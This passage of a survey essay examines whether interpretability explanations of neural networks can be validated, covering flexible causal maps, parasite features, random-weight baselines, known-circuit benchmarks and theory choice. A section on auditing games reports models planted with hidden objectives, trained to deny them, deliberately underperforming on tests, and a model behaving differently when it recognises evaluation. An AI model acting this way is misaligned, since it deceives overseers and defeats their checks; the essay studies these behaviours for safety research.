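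- The network is large enough, and its layers are suitably ordered, to provide neurons for every step of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because the map φ can itself perform the algorithm's computation. By the second assumption, a layer's activations uniquely identify the input, so φ can convert the activations for "2 × (3 + 5)" into a list that contains an 8, even if the network never adds 3 and 5. When a researcher replaces the 8 with a 3, no ordinary input produces the resulting list, so φ⁻¹ can convert it into any activations. By the third assumption, some activations make the network answer 6, and φ⁻¹ can convert the list into those. There are only countably many such lists, which leaves enough activations to match each list with a different set. The swap then produces the predicted answer, although the network has done neither the addition nor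 the multiplication.

The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train some. They used small reversible neural networks as maps and tested them on Pythia, a family of open language models, with the task of identifying the indirect object of a sentence. The proposed algorithm notes whether the person who gives something was named first or second, then picks the other name. The maps reached 100% accuracy even on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. Maps limited to rotations came close to 100% only on the fully trained model.

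Differences between layers that appear with simple maps can also disappear with flexible ones. In another experiment, a small network judged whether two pairs of objects matched, meaning that the objects were the same in both pairs or different in both. With rotations, the proposed algorithm fitted the early layers much better than the third, which seemed to show where the network makes its comparisons. With flexible maps, it fitted every layer almost perfectly. However, another algorithm for this task stayed at around 50%, no better than guessing, even with flexible maps. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited size of their maps.

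### Do stricter maps or new cases solve the problem?

Restricting φ to simple maps can avoid this problem, and Sutter and colleagues agree that their result doesn't apply to rotations. But using only rotations assumes that networks store information along straight directions in the space of activations, and a rotation will miss anything stored in a more complicated way. Researchers therefore have to choose between maps that may be too weak and maps that may find anything, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to make that choice. An older debate about probes had the same difficulty, because a complex probe can memorise an answer that the model does not use, and researchers never settled how complex a probe should be.

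Another remedy is to test the explanation on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with entirely different names, its accuracy was low, although the same kind of map had done well on new sentences with familiar names. The new cases therefore have to differ from the old ones in a way that should not matter if the explanation is right, and holding back some of the data does not ensure this.

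Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) build their reply on this idea in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. Geiger helped to develop distributed alignment search. They compare the theorem with an old argument by Hilary Putnam and John Searle that almost anything runs almost any program, if running a program only requires some mapping between a physical system's states and the program's. Philosophers hoped to avoid this conclusion by also requiring the right causal relations, but Geiger, Harding and Icard concede that, given the theorem, this does not help if the mapping is unrestricted.

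Geiger and colleagues accept that, in a minimal sense, the network implements all these algorithms, since each comes with a recipe for controlling the network, but they deny that every one is a good explanation. People usually want to know what a system will do with unfamiliar inputs or after more training, not just to explain a fixed list of answers. Suppose a child sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and can judge whether both pairs match or both differ. If she does this by comparing the items within each pair and then comparing the results, she should also manage when arrows replace the faces, provided she can tell up from down. An algorithm that fits only because of a contrived mapping supports no such prediction. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that variables found with linear maps, which include rotations, help predict how language models handle variations on a task. They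 expect the right restriction on maps to differ between systems and tasks, so their reply does not provide a general rule.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) later weakened the case for relying on simple maps alone by showing, in *Parasite Features*, that even linear maps can produce spurious matches. They begin with an imaginary language model that correctly chooses "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. Someone adds a neuron that records whether the subject is male or female but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. But a linear map can combine this neuron with the direction that controls the verb. Swapping the combined feature between "the man" and "the woman" then changes "is" to "are", as if the model made its verbs agree with gender. They call this a parasite feature. It joins a direction that distinguishes the inputs to one that steers the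 output, although the model does not connect the two in normal use.

They found the same thing in real models. In Pythia-1b, they trained a map that made the subject's gender control the verb, and it also worked on sentences not used in training. Their addition example is more troubling because the proposed explanation was plausible. One hypothesis, from an established benchmark, is that a model adding 27 and 64 stores whether it has to carry a one. If so, replacing that stored value with the one from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable in Llama-3.1-8B, which gets 99.1% of these sums right. A slightly more flexible linear map found one that controlled the answer as predicted.

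But when Sutter and colleagues removed the two dimensions that the map used, the model still got 98.8% of the sums right. Removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%, so the supposed carry variable contributed very little. The researchers acknowledge that other parts of the model may have compensated, and that the model may store the carry in a non-linear form. They also made a carry shift the answer by amounts other than ten, which is not how addition works. Their examples are related to the "interpretability illusions" that researchers have argued about since 2023, but a parasite feature can use two directions that are both active in ordinary text.

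Sutter and colleagues prove that parasite features can also arise with rotations, though under stricter conditions. So restricting the map reduces spurious matches but does not rule them out. A high score on swaps needs support from other experiments, such as removing the supposed variable to see whether the model's behaviour depends on it.

### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for those that would pass by chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability has a similar problem. They fed 300 sentences from film reviews to a language model with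 random weights, and a simple probe could still use its activations to tell positive from negative reviews better than chance.

The salmon served as a null baseline, a case where there is nothing to find, so a sound method should report nothing. An early example in AI involved saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a network's decision. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced networks' trained weights with random ones and found that saliency maps could still look convincing. If a map barely changes when the network loses everything it learned, the map can't reveal much about what the network learned.

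In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same check to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each SAE and had another language model describe them. To score a description, they gave the language model texts with certain words marked and asked it to judge, using the description, whether the marked words were the ones that activated the feature.

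Trained and random models often got similar scores, and in the largest model their results overlapped. As a control, the researchers fed a trained model fresh random noise for each word, so that a word never had the same representation twice. Its scores were close to chance, which shows that the scoring method can detect a complete absence of structure. The scores do distinguish trained from random models in some settings. The random versions of the smallest models scored relatively low, and earlier work on a one-layer transformer had found a clear difference between trained and random weights.

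The descriptions of the random models' features may have been accurate. Many of these features responded to a single word, such as "papers" or "small", and a label that mentions the word is correct. A random network still passes on information about its input, and because each word is rare, that information may already have the sparse structure that SAEs look for. An accurate label is therefore not evidence that the model *learned* something. Heap and colleagues found that features in the later layers of trained models were more abstract and responded to a wider range of words. One, for example, responded to phrases about economic development. This difference showed up in a simple measure of how many different words activate a feature, but not in the average interpretability score. They do not conclude that SAEs find nothing of value in trained models, and they tested only Pythia models,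 on one collection of text.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one version, the directions that represent features stayed at their random starting values. In another, they could change during training but had to remain close to those values. The fully trained SAEs had only a small advantage on most measures:

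| Measure | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing the model's output as intended | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The SAEs in the second version were partly random, but they could still learn a fair amount. Each direction had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting value, on a scale where 1 means identical. Such a direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a meaningful feature unrelated to its starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Even so, the results show that an SAE can score well without discovering the model's own features from scratch. Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. The SAEs reproduced 71% of the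 variation in the activations, but three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%.

### Treating explanations as estimates

The simplest way to use a null baseline is to run the same analysis on the trained network and on many randomised copies. Suppose a probe detects sentiment in a trained model with 80% accuracy. If it does at least as well on 30 of 100 randomised copies, the result is unremarkable. If it doesn't exceed 65% on any of them, training has probably made a difference. Méloux and colleagues applied this kind of test to probes, which eliminated some false discoveries and made the remaining effects considerably smaller.

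They consider this a very low bar. A comparison with random weights can show that training matters, but not which of two explanations of the trained model is right. They see false discoveries as a symptom of non-identifiability. Methods that look only for correlations can fit the same data in many ways. Experiments that change the model have a different problem, because large networks often contain several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour alone. In both cases, the reported explanation may depend on the researchers' choice of data or settings and may fail on new inputs.

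Méloux and colleagues therefore propose to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Just as a pollster estimates a party's support from a sample of voters, an interpretability researcher would estimate an explanation, θ, from records of a model's calculations. The researcher first has to state which explanations are possible and what data each would produce. The explanations are identifiable if different ones always predict different data:

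θ ≠ θ′ implies P_θ ≠ P_θ′

If two explanations predict the same probability distribution for the data, more data of that kind will never distinguish them, and the researcher needs a different experiment. For example, watching a model solve ordinary arithmetic problems may not show whether a part stores an intermediate sum or is unused, but swapping the part's activation can.

Under this proposal, a researcher would test a finding against specific alternatives and report how uncertain it is. They could check whether a method tends to find the right explanation on average, how much its results vary between samples, and whether they converge as the amount of data grows. Error bars alone are not enough, because if a method always selects the same one of several equally good explanations, its results will look more certain than they are. A test also cannot reveal a rival explanation that nobody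 included. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that identifiability is still only an analogy in interpretability, because researchers have not yet stated their questions as precise statistical problems.

### Living with rival explanations

These findings bear more directly on whether anyone is justified in believing a particular explanation of a network than on whether a single correct one exists. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's ur-explanation, the account that a network's own structure supposedly contains, could still exist even if no current test can identify it. But if no conceivable test could distinguish between the rival explanations, it would be less clear what made one of them correct.

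One response is to accept several explanations, which is often harmless. Accounts of a network's overall strategy and of its individual neurons answer different questions, and if a network contains two circuits that do the same job, a full explanation should mention both. In physics, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. The rivals that Méloux and colleagues found in their XOR network are harder to reconcile, because they answer the same question at the same level of detail. Someone who accepts them all has to give up the idea of one correct explanation, at least for this question, and say that there may be no fact about which logic gate a neuron implements, only about which descriptions fit. Geiger and colleagues take a more moderate position, allowing that a network implements many algorithms but regarding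 some as much better explanations than others.

People who want a single correct explanation can add requirements beyond the current tests. Requiring simplicity may not be enough, since neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation in the XOR experiments. It would also be odd to reject an entirely different account because it uses one more neuron, and it is disputed whether simplicity and other explanatory virtues are signs of truth. Other requirements bring in new evidence. Researchers could require an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states, to give causal grounds for whatever it leaves out, or to pass several independent kinds of test. People who take this approach still aim for one correct explanation, but they accept that passing the current tests does not show that anyone has found it. Méloux and colleagues doubt that this goal is always achievable,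 because the necessary constraints may be unrealistic and some searches are too hard to compute.

The remaining response is to require only that an explanation helps people predict and control the model. The dead salmons paper favours this approach. This approach is the largest concession, since its supporters need not claim that the model really performs the steps in the explanation. The choice between rivals still matters, because two explanations can agree on every prompt tested so far and disagree about the next one, and a safety team that relies on the wrong one may fail to predict what the model does. Usefulness also depends on the task. A researcher can use the supposed carry variable in Llama to change the answer to a sum by ten. Anyone who used it to predict what would happen if that part of the model failed would expect wrong answers, but the model would still add correctly.

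## Can known answers or practical results decide?

If rival explanations pass the same tests, researchers need another way to tell which is right. They can check whether their methods correctly explain a system whose workings they already know. They can also use an explanation for a practical task, such as exposing or correcting a model's bad behaviour, and treat success as evidence that the explanation is right.

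### Neuroscience methods on a known chip

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) used standard methods from brain research to analyse the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers. Engineers understand this chip completely, and a simulation reproduces the state of all 3,510 of its transistors. Jonas and Kording treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

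Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors in a simulated microprocessor one at a time, much as interpretability researchers ablate parts of a network, and checked whether each of three video games still started. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games, and a few transistors mattered for only one game. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, and none is specialised for a game, so a naive researcher who announced the discovery of a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be wrong.

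Other methods had similar problems. Some transistors' activity closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although Jonas and Kording knew that these transistors had no direct role in setting it. Another method infers that one region influences a second if the first region's past activity helps to predict the second's. It found some real connections and missed others. Condensing the activity of all the transistors into six patterns revealed the chip's clock signal, which is real but explains little about how the chip processes information.

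Most of these measurements were accurate, and the errors came from interpreting them. Donkey Kong really does not start without certain transistors. Jonas and Kording had no numerical score for understanding, but they could compare their results with what electrical engineering students learn about processors, and the results fell far short.

A brain is not a processor, and Jonas and Kording agree that one should generalise cautiously from one to the other, but they point out that the chip should be easier to understand because it is small and deterministic and has only one type of transistor. They also think that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. Interpretability researchers who study language models have an advantage here, because they can come close to this condition by choosing a narrow task and carefully matched prompts.

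### Networks with a known algorithm

Researchers can get a known answer for a neural network by building the network themselves. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that translates short programs into the weights of a transformer. One program calculates, at each position in a text, what fraction of the characters so far are "x". In the compiled network, one layer marks each character with 1 if it is an "x" and 0 otherwise, and an attention head then averages the marks up to each position. For the text "xacx", the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. An interpretability method that reports a different mechanism for this network is wrong.

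Compiled networks look very unlike trained ones, though. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) note in *InterpBench* that most of the weights and activations in compiled networks are zero and that no features are in superposition, so a method might succeed only because of these properties. They therefore used gradient descent to train networks to run known algorithms. They assigned each step of an algorithm to a part of the network and swapped activations between inputs throughout training. The training procedure penalised the network if a swap in an assigned part did not have the effect that the algorithm predicted, or if a swap in any other part changed the output. They added the second penalty because an earlier version without it had let unassigned parts do some of the computation. The collection contains 85 networks that run short programs and one that runs a simplified version of the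 indirect-object circuit.

Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the networks to compare five methods for finding circuits. They scored each method by how reliably it ranked connections in the true circuit above other connections. The two best methods were ACDC, which patches connections and keeps those that matter, and attribution patching with integrated gradients. Attribution patching saves time by estimating the effect of each patch from the network's gradients instead of carrying it out. The integrated gradients version makes this estimate in several small steps, and the plain version did poorly. ACDC also clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns which parts of a network it can switch off. Earlier comparisons, which relied mostly on circuits people had found by hand, had shown no significant difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing.

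It is debatable how far such results apply to ordinary models. To know a network's algorithm in advance, researchers have to force it on the network, which may then not resemble a normally trained one. Gupta and colleagues offer some evidence that their networks do resemble normal ones. The weights were distributed in much the same way, and ablating the parts that ACDC rejected affected both kinds of network similarly. But each of their networks is tiny and performs a single task.

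They reply that this makes the benchmark a "worst-case analysis", since a method that can't find the circuit in such a simple network is unlikely to find one in a large language model. If so, failure on the benchmark is more informative than success. But failure can also mislead, because training the networks until they passed every swap left them with unusually small gradients, which may have handicapped gradient-based methods.

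The answers also may not be fully known. A compiled network's weights guarantee the algorithm, but for a trained network the evidence is that swapping activations has the right effects, and rival algorithms can sometimes pass that test too. When Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero instead of swapping them, parts outside the supposed circuits affected the output. They acknowledge that the circuits may not be "entirely true", but note that many researchers consider this method, zero ablation, unreliable.

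### Ranking methods on ordinary models

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced a larger benchmark based mostly on ordinary language models: GPT-2 small and one model each from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The tasks are identifying indirect objects, arithmetic, and two sets of multiple-choice questions. Nobody knows the true circuits in these models, so the benchmark scores methods by faithfulness. Each method has to produce circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. If f(Cₖ) is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a proportion k of the connections, the method's distance from the model is

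distance = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

A distance of 0 would mean that the circuits matched the model at every size. Attribution patching with integrated gradients did best on average.

The benchmark also includes one network with a known circuit, trained the same way as the networks in InterpBench. For the indirect-object task, the table compares how well some methods did on that network with how faithful their circuits were in GPT-2.

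| Method | Distance from GPT-2 (lower is better) | Finding the known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of connections | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Patching each connection | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| Tracing information flow without interventions | 0.42 | 0.71 |

Patching each connection gave the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 but did worse than random choice at finding the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it may have done badly because it is slow and they ran it on fewer examples. They add that the effects of removing single connections may not predict the effect of removing many together. The method that only traces information flow scored poorly on faithfulness but well on the known circuit. One known circuit is weak evidence, and the two scores come from different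 networks, but the results give reason to doubt that the method with the most faithful circuits is also the best at finding the true one.

In another part of the benchmark, methods have to locate a variable, such as the position of the correct answer in a list of choices. Distributed alignment search, which uses rotations, did best, and SAE features were no better than ordinary neurons. No method did well at finding the carry variable in addition. The best score in any layer was 65% for the Llama model, and the results for the Gemma model were no better than chance. Because the true algorithm is unknown, these low scores could mean that the methods failed or that the models have no such variable.

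Mueller and colleagues hoped that more complex maps would do better. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used the benchmark, confirms that non-linear methods were substantially better at locating variables. But Sutter and colleagues had shown that sufficiently flexible maps can find almost any algorithm in almost any network, so the higher scores may not mean the methods are closer to the truth.

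### Searching for planted behaviour

Auditing games combine a known answer with a practical task. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, then challenged four teams to discover it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training in ways the developers did not intend. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams succeeded. In another game from 2025, auditors who saw only the models' inputs and outputs could not identify which models deliberately underperformed on tests. Four teams are too few to compare methods, and people cannot repeat a game once they know the answer.

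Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human auditors with an AI agent. They gave each version of a Llama model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They used two ways of instilling each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess to it, which made 56 models. The agent chatted with a model, usually with one additional tool, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An audit counted as successful if any guess was right.

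With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tools did not look inside the model. The most successful one raised the success rate to 58.0% by having a helper model write the beginnings of many different texts for the audited model to continue. Tools that read or changed activations helped with some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. When such models had received the stronger training instead, these tools lowered the rate by almost four percentage points. One tool, meant to make models more honest, reduced overall success to 22.3%, partly because the models then admitted to faults they did not have.

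Useful evidence from a tool does not always lead to a successful audit. One model was biased against AI regulation, and the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, whose features related to regulation and criticism of government. Another model had a habit of writing code that worked only on the test cases. The SAE's features related to competitive programming, which was a good clue, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and coding. Sheshadri and colleagues call this failure to use a tool's evidence the "tool-to-agent gap". Because of this gap, a failed audit does not mean that the information about the model's internals was wrong.

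A successful audit does not confirm an account of the model's internals either, because the auditors know what behaviour they planted but not how the model implements it. An agent that discovers the bias against regulation by chatting with the model has described the model's behaviour correctly without explaining it. To test a mechanistic explanation, a game would have to require an answer that depends on the mechanism, such as the effect of a particular ablation. The objection about realism also applies here. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planting a behaviour through narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model, which may make the behaviour easier to find than one that emerges in ordinary training.

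### Judging research by its results

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose judging interpretability research mainly by its practical results. They advise researchers to choose a long-term goal related to AI safety, then find a measurable "proxy task" on current models that tracks progress towards it. They also advise trying simple methods, such as prompting, before complicated ones.

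Nanda and colleagues take their main example from Anthropic. When the company tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the rate had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model often recognised that it was being tested and behaved accordingly. Researchers found a pattern of activations associated with this awareness by comparing a single pair of prompts. When they subtracted the pattern from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Nanda and colleagues emphasise that this worked even though the researchers had a very incomplete understanding of the model. They also acknowledge that it is hard to verify that such an intervention works by reducing the model's awareness of the test and not through some side effect.

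Nanda and colleagues came to this view partly because of their own work on SAEs. They spent much of 2024 improving measures such as how accurately SAEs reconstruct activations, but could not say what a better score meant. They learned more from practical tasks, several of which had disappointing results. They still credit SAEs with some discoveries, including that of a model's hidden goal. They warn that proxy tasks can also mislead. For example, a lie detector that detects only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

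A proxy task can also test understanding. For example, if a single direction in a model's activations controls refusal, removing it should make the model comply with harmful requests. On this reading, the pragmatic approach still requires an explanation to make true predictions.

Critics worry that this standard would leave out valuable research. One commenter on the post argued that nobody could have planned the most important breakthroughs around their payoff, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, warns that if interpretability has to compete with simpler methods on practical tasks, the research that survives will be whatever beat those methods, which may not be the research that produced the most understanding.

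### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the more ambitious aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares it to finding a fault in a program with a debugger instead of printing a few values and guessing what went wrong. A debugger shows the program's internal state and often reveals several mistaken assumptions at once. Gao thinks a similar view of a model's internals would help most when its behaviour fits more than one hypothesis, for instance about whether it is scheming against its developers. He also expects future models to differ greatly from current ones. If people know why a safety method works, they have a better chance of noticing when it is about to stop working.

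Gao admits that "full understanding" has no precise definition, but argues that researchers can still measure progress by replacing parts of a model with simulations based on an explanation and checking how much performance drops. Every current method scores zero on the strictest measures yet devised, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. A commenter objected that full understanding is unattainable because a person would have to rule out any hidden structure that might invalidate the explanation, and models contain too much detail for that. The commenter saw little reason to call the aim ambitious if it is only to be more reliable than pragmatic methods.

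An earlier online debate, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, shows how demanding such measures may have to be. Suppose researchers replace part of a model with their explanation of it and recover 90% of the performance they would lose by ablating that part. By a similar measure, the far less capable GPT-2 already achieves most of GPT-4's performance, so the explanation might cover only abilities that GPT-2 also has and miss everything that makes the larger model dangerous. One participant estimated that explanations of large models would need to recover about 99%. Another doubted that anyone could reach 99%, because models contain so many small, interacting rules of thumb, and replied that the important differences between models are probably concentrated in a few crucial places. If so, even a high average score is a poor guide, and researchers should test the explanation on the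 cases that matter.

### From useful to correct

A practical success might seem to prove an explanation if the explanation told researchers where to intervene. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this reasoning on the storage of facts. Researchers had used a method called causal tracing to find where a language model keeps a fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They add random noise to the model's representation of "Space Needle", so that the probability of "Seattle" falls, in one example from 92.3% to 0.1%. Then they restore the original activations in a few neighbouring layers:

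tracing effect = p(Seattle | noise, layers restored) − p(Seattle | noise)

A large effect suggests that these layers carry the fact. On average, tracing pointed to early layers, so the developers of an editing method called ROME chose to change facts in an early layer. ROME worked well, which seemed to confirm the account of where models store facts.

Hase and colleagues checked this for 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. If the account is right, editing a layer should work best for facts with a strong tracing effect there. In layer 6, ROME's usual target, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

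One reason may be that there was little variation in edit success to explain. ROME's average success was above 96% in every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last. This also makes a successful edit weak evidence about where a fact is stored. Someone who changed a fact by editing layer 13 and concluded that the model stored it there could have reached the same conclusion about almost any other layer. Results were similar with other editing methods and other models. Tracing did help to predict success when Hase and colleagues redesigned the editing task to resemble tracing, but even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose one.

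Hase and colleagues still consider causal tracing a reasonable way to study how models store facts. Their results are compatible with tracing correctly locating a fact without showing where to edit it. Since each layer passes its results on to later ones, an edit to one layer may override information from another.

Control can succeed even when the explanation behind it is wrong, because many interventions can have the same effect. Sutter and colleagues' "carry" variable, which the model hardly needed, is one example. Conversely, a correct explanation may not give control. GPT-2 has spare attention heads that take over when researchers remove the ones that normally copy a name, so even someone with an accurate description of the usual heads could not stop the behaviour by removing them. An intervention can also be too crude to change one of a part's functions without disturbing the others.

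A practical test can sometimes distinguish between rival explanations. Suppose that removing a certain direction from a model's activations makes it comply with harmful requests. The direction might represent the decision to refuse or the judgement that a request is harmful, and both hypotheses predict this result. Researchers could test them by adding the direction to the activations while the model processes a harmless request, then asking it whether the request is harmful. If the direction represents harm, the model should now answer yes. If it represents only refusal, the model may refuse the request but should still answer that it is harmless.

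## How far can one researcher's judgement be trusted?

Experiments and practical results can rule out many explanations, but a researcher still has to decide which tests to run, how much weight to give each result and when the evidence is good enough. Two competent researchers may decide differently, in interpretability as in other fields.

### Shared values, different weights

In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, written in the 1970s, the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn lists five characteristics of a good scientific theory. It should be accurate, consistent with itself and with other accepted theories, broad in scope, simple, and fruitful, meaning that it leads to new discoveries. Kuhn thought that scientists share these criteria and cannot do without them. But each is vague enough for people to apply it differently, and the criteria often conflict.

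His main example is the choice between Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the Earth at the centre, and Copernicus's, which put the Sun there. Accuracy did not favour Copernicus until Kepler revised the system more than sixty years after Copernicus's death. Consistency favoured Ptolemy, because the physics of the time explained falling stones and water pumps by assuming that the Earth stood still. Simplicity favoured Copernicus, but only in one sense. Calculating a planet's position took about as much work in either system, but to explain the broad pattern of the planets' movements, Copernicus needed one circle per planet and Ptolemy needed two. This persuaded Kepler and Galileo, but most astronomers spent their time calculating positions and gained nothing from it.

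Accuracy alone may not settle which of two theories is better, because each can explain facts that the other can't. The oxygen theory of combustion accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions. The older phlogiston theory did not, but it explained why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. Chemists had to decide which of these facts mattered more.

Critics accused Kuhn of reducing theory choice to "mob psychology". He replied that scientists have good reasons for their choices, though not proof. In his view, the criteria for choosing a theory work as values, which guide the choice without determining it. *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* objects to the word "values" because it suggests that scientists choose their criteria freely. People with different values can agree to disagree, but if they disagree about a fact, at least one of them is wrong. A researcher's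 preference for the simpler of two circuits is a matter of taste if simplicity is only a value, but it can be right or wrong if simpler explanations are more likely to be true.

### Explanatory virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi take the second view in *Evaluating Explanations*. They call a property of explanations a virtue if it is a reliable sign of truth, and a value if researchers prize it. Ideally, researchers would prize the virtues. Their list of virtues combines Kuhn's criteria with ideas from Bayesian statistics, the physicist David Deutsch, and philosophers who think explanations should appeal to general laws.

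They define most of the virtues mathematically, so that different researchers can calculate the same thing. For an explanation E, accuracy is the probability that E gives to the data researchers had when they devised it, and fruitfulness is the probability that E gives to later data. Simplicity has three possible measures: the number of things the explanation mentions, the length of its description in bits, and the length of the shortest computer program that could generate it. Deutsch's contribution is that a good explanation is hard to vary. This means that no small edit to it would increase

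log(accuracy) − complexity

A researcher could add a special case to an explanation to cover a result that doesn't fit. The explanation would become more accurate, but if its complexity increased by more than its accuracy, the original was better.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the framework to find weaknesses in current methods. They conclude that circuit research produces testable explanations but does little to unify them, because researchers usually study one circuit at a time and rarely ask how the circuits for related tasks fit together.

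The framework still leaves room for personal judgement. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues, but they accept that researchers with different goals may weigh the virtues differently. In an invented example, the choice between two explanations depends on how a researcher weighs simplicity against accuracy. According to explanation A, a circuit makes a chatbot refuse any request that mentions a weapon. Explanation B adds exceptions for museums, films and kitchen knives. A takes 100 bits to write down and B takes 300, but B predicts the chatbot's behaviour better. The base-2 logarithm of the probability it gives to the test results is −150, compared with −300 for A, where closer to zero is better.

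| | Explanation A | Explanation B | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | −300 − 100 = −400 | −150 − 300 = −450 | A |
| Accuracy counts double | 2 × (−300) − 100 = −700 | 2 × (−150) − 300 = −600 | B |

A scientist looking for a general account of refusals might weight all the virtues of an explanation equally, while an engineer who has to predict the chatbot's behaviour next week might give accuracy double weight. They agree about the data and which virtues matter, but prefer different explanations.

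More data can sometimes settle such a disagreement. If the same pattern held for twice as many prompts, both logarithms would double and B would win even with equal weights. But if two explanations predict the data equally well, as many did for the XOR network, the choice may depend on how one measures simplicity. Researchers usually judge the simplicity of an SAE's account by how few features are active at once. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe how measuring the length of the description in bits instead avoided unwanted feature splitting and gave a principled way to choose the number of features. Two people who both want a simple account could therefore end up with different features.

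### The case for looking closely

In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic say they think interpretability should rely more on direct observation than mature sciences do. They point out that biologists discovered cells by looking through a microscope, long before anyone counted white blood cells to study cancer. Experiments in a mature field can often test known hypotheses against each other, but in a young field nobody may have thought of the right hypothesis yet. A physicist in the 1800s who listed every source of the Sun's energy they could think of would have missed nuclear physics. Olah and Jermyn argue that a single number gives researchers too little information to guide them through so many possibilities.

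Olah and Jermyn decide whether an observation is real by looking for a "signal of structure", a pattern that cannot come from the measuring instrument or any other outside source and so must reflect something in the object itself. The cells Robert Hooke saw through a microscope and drew in the 17th century were too detailed to be a flaw in the lens and too regular to be noise. Olah and Jermyn's examples from interpretability include the weights that connect curve detectors, neurons in an image classifier that respond to curves. These weights form a pattern too complex to have arisen by chance.

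They add that such findings are convincing even if the researcher picked them from many dull ones. A rough calculation supports this. If a pattern has a one in a billion chance of appearing in random data, someone who examines a thousand random cases has only about a one in a million chance of finding it. The patterns in the dead salmon's brain scan were far simpler.

Ruling out chance does not show what a pattern means, and Olah and Jermyn acknowledge that people could argue over how to interpret the curve detectors. The structure may also come from the input rather than the model. Some saliency maps look impressively detailed because they copy the outlines of the original photograph, and some of the features Heap and colleagues found in untrained networks probably reflected patterns in the text. Olah and Jermyn admit that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" in this kind of research.

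Olah and Jermyn think numbers can be just as misleading. The four datasets in Anscombe's quartet have the same averages, spread and correlation but look completely different on a graph. They criticise papers that define a metric and measure it carefully without establishing that it tracks the property of interest. They nearly made this mistake themselves. A new way of training SAEs looked promising from its summary statistics, but when they looked at the resulting features, they realised that the statistics were misleading.

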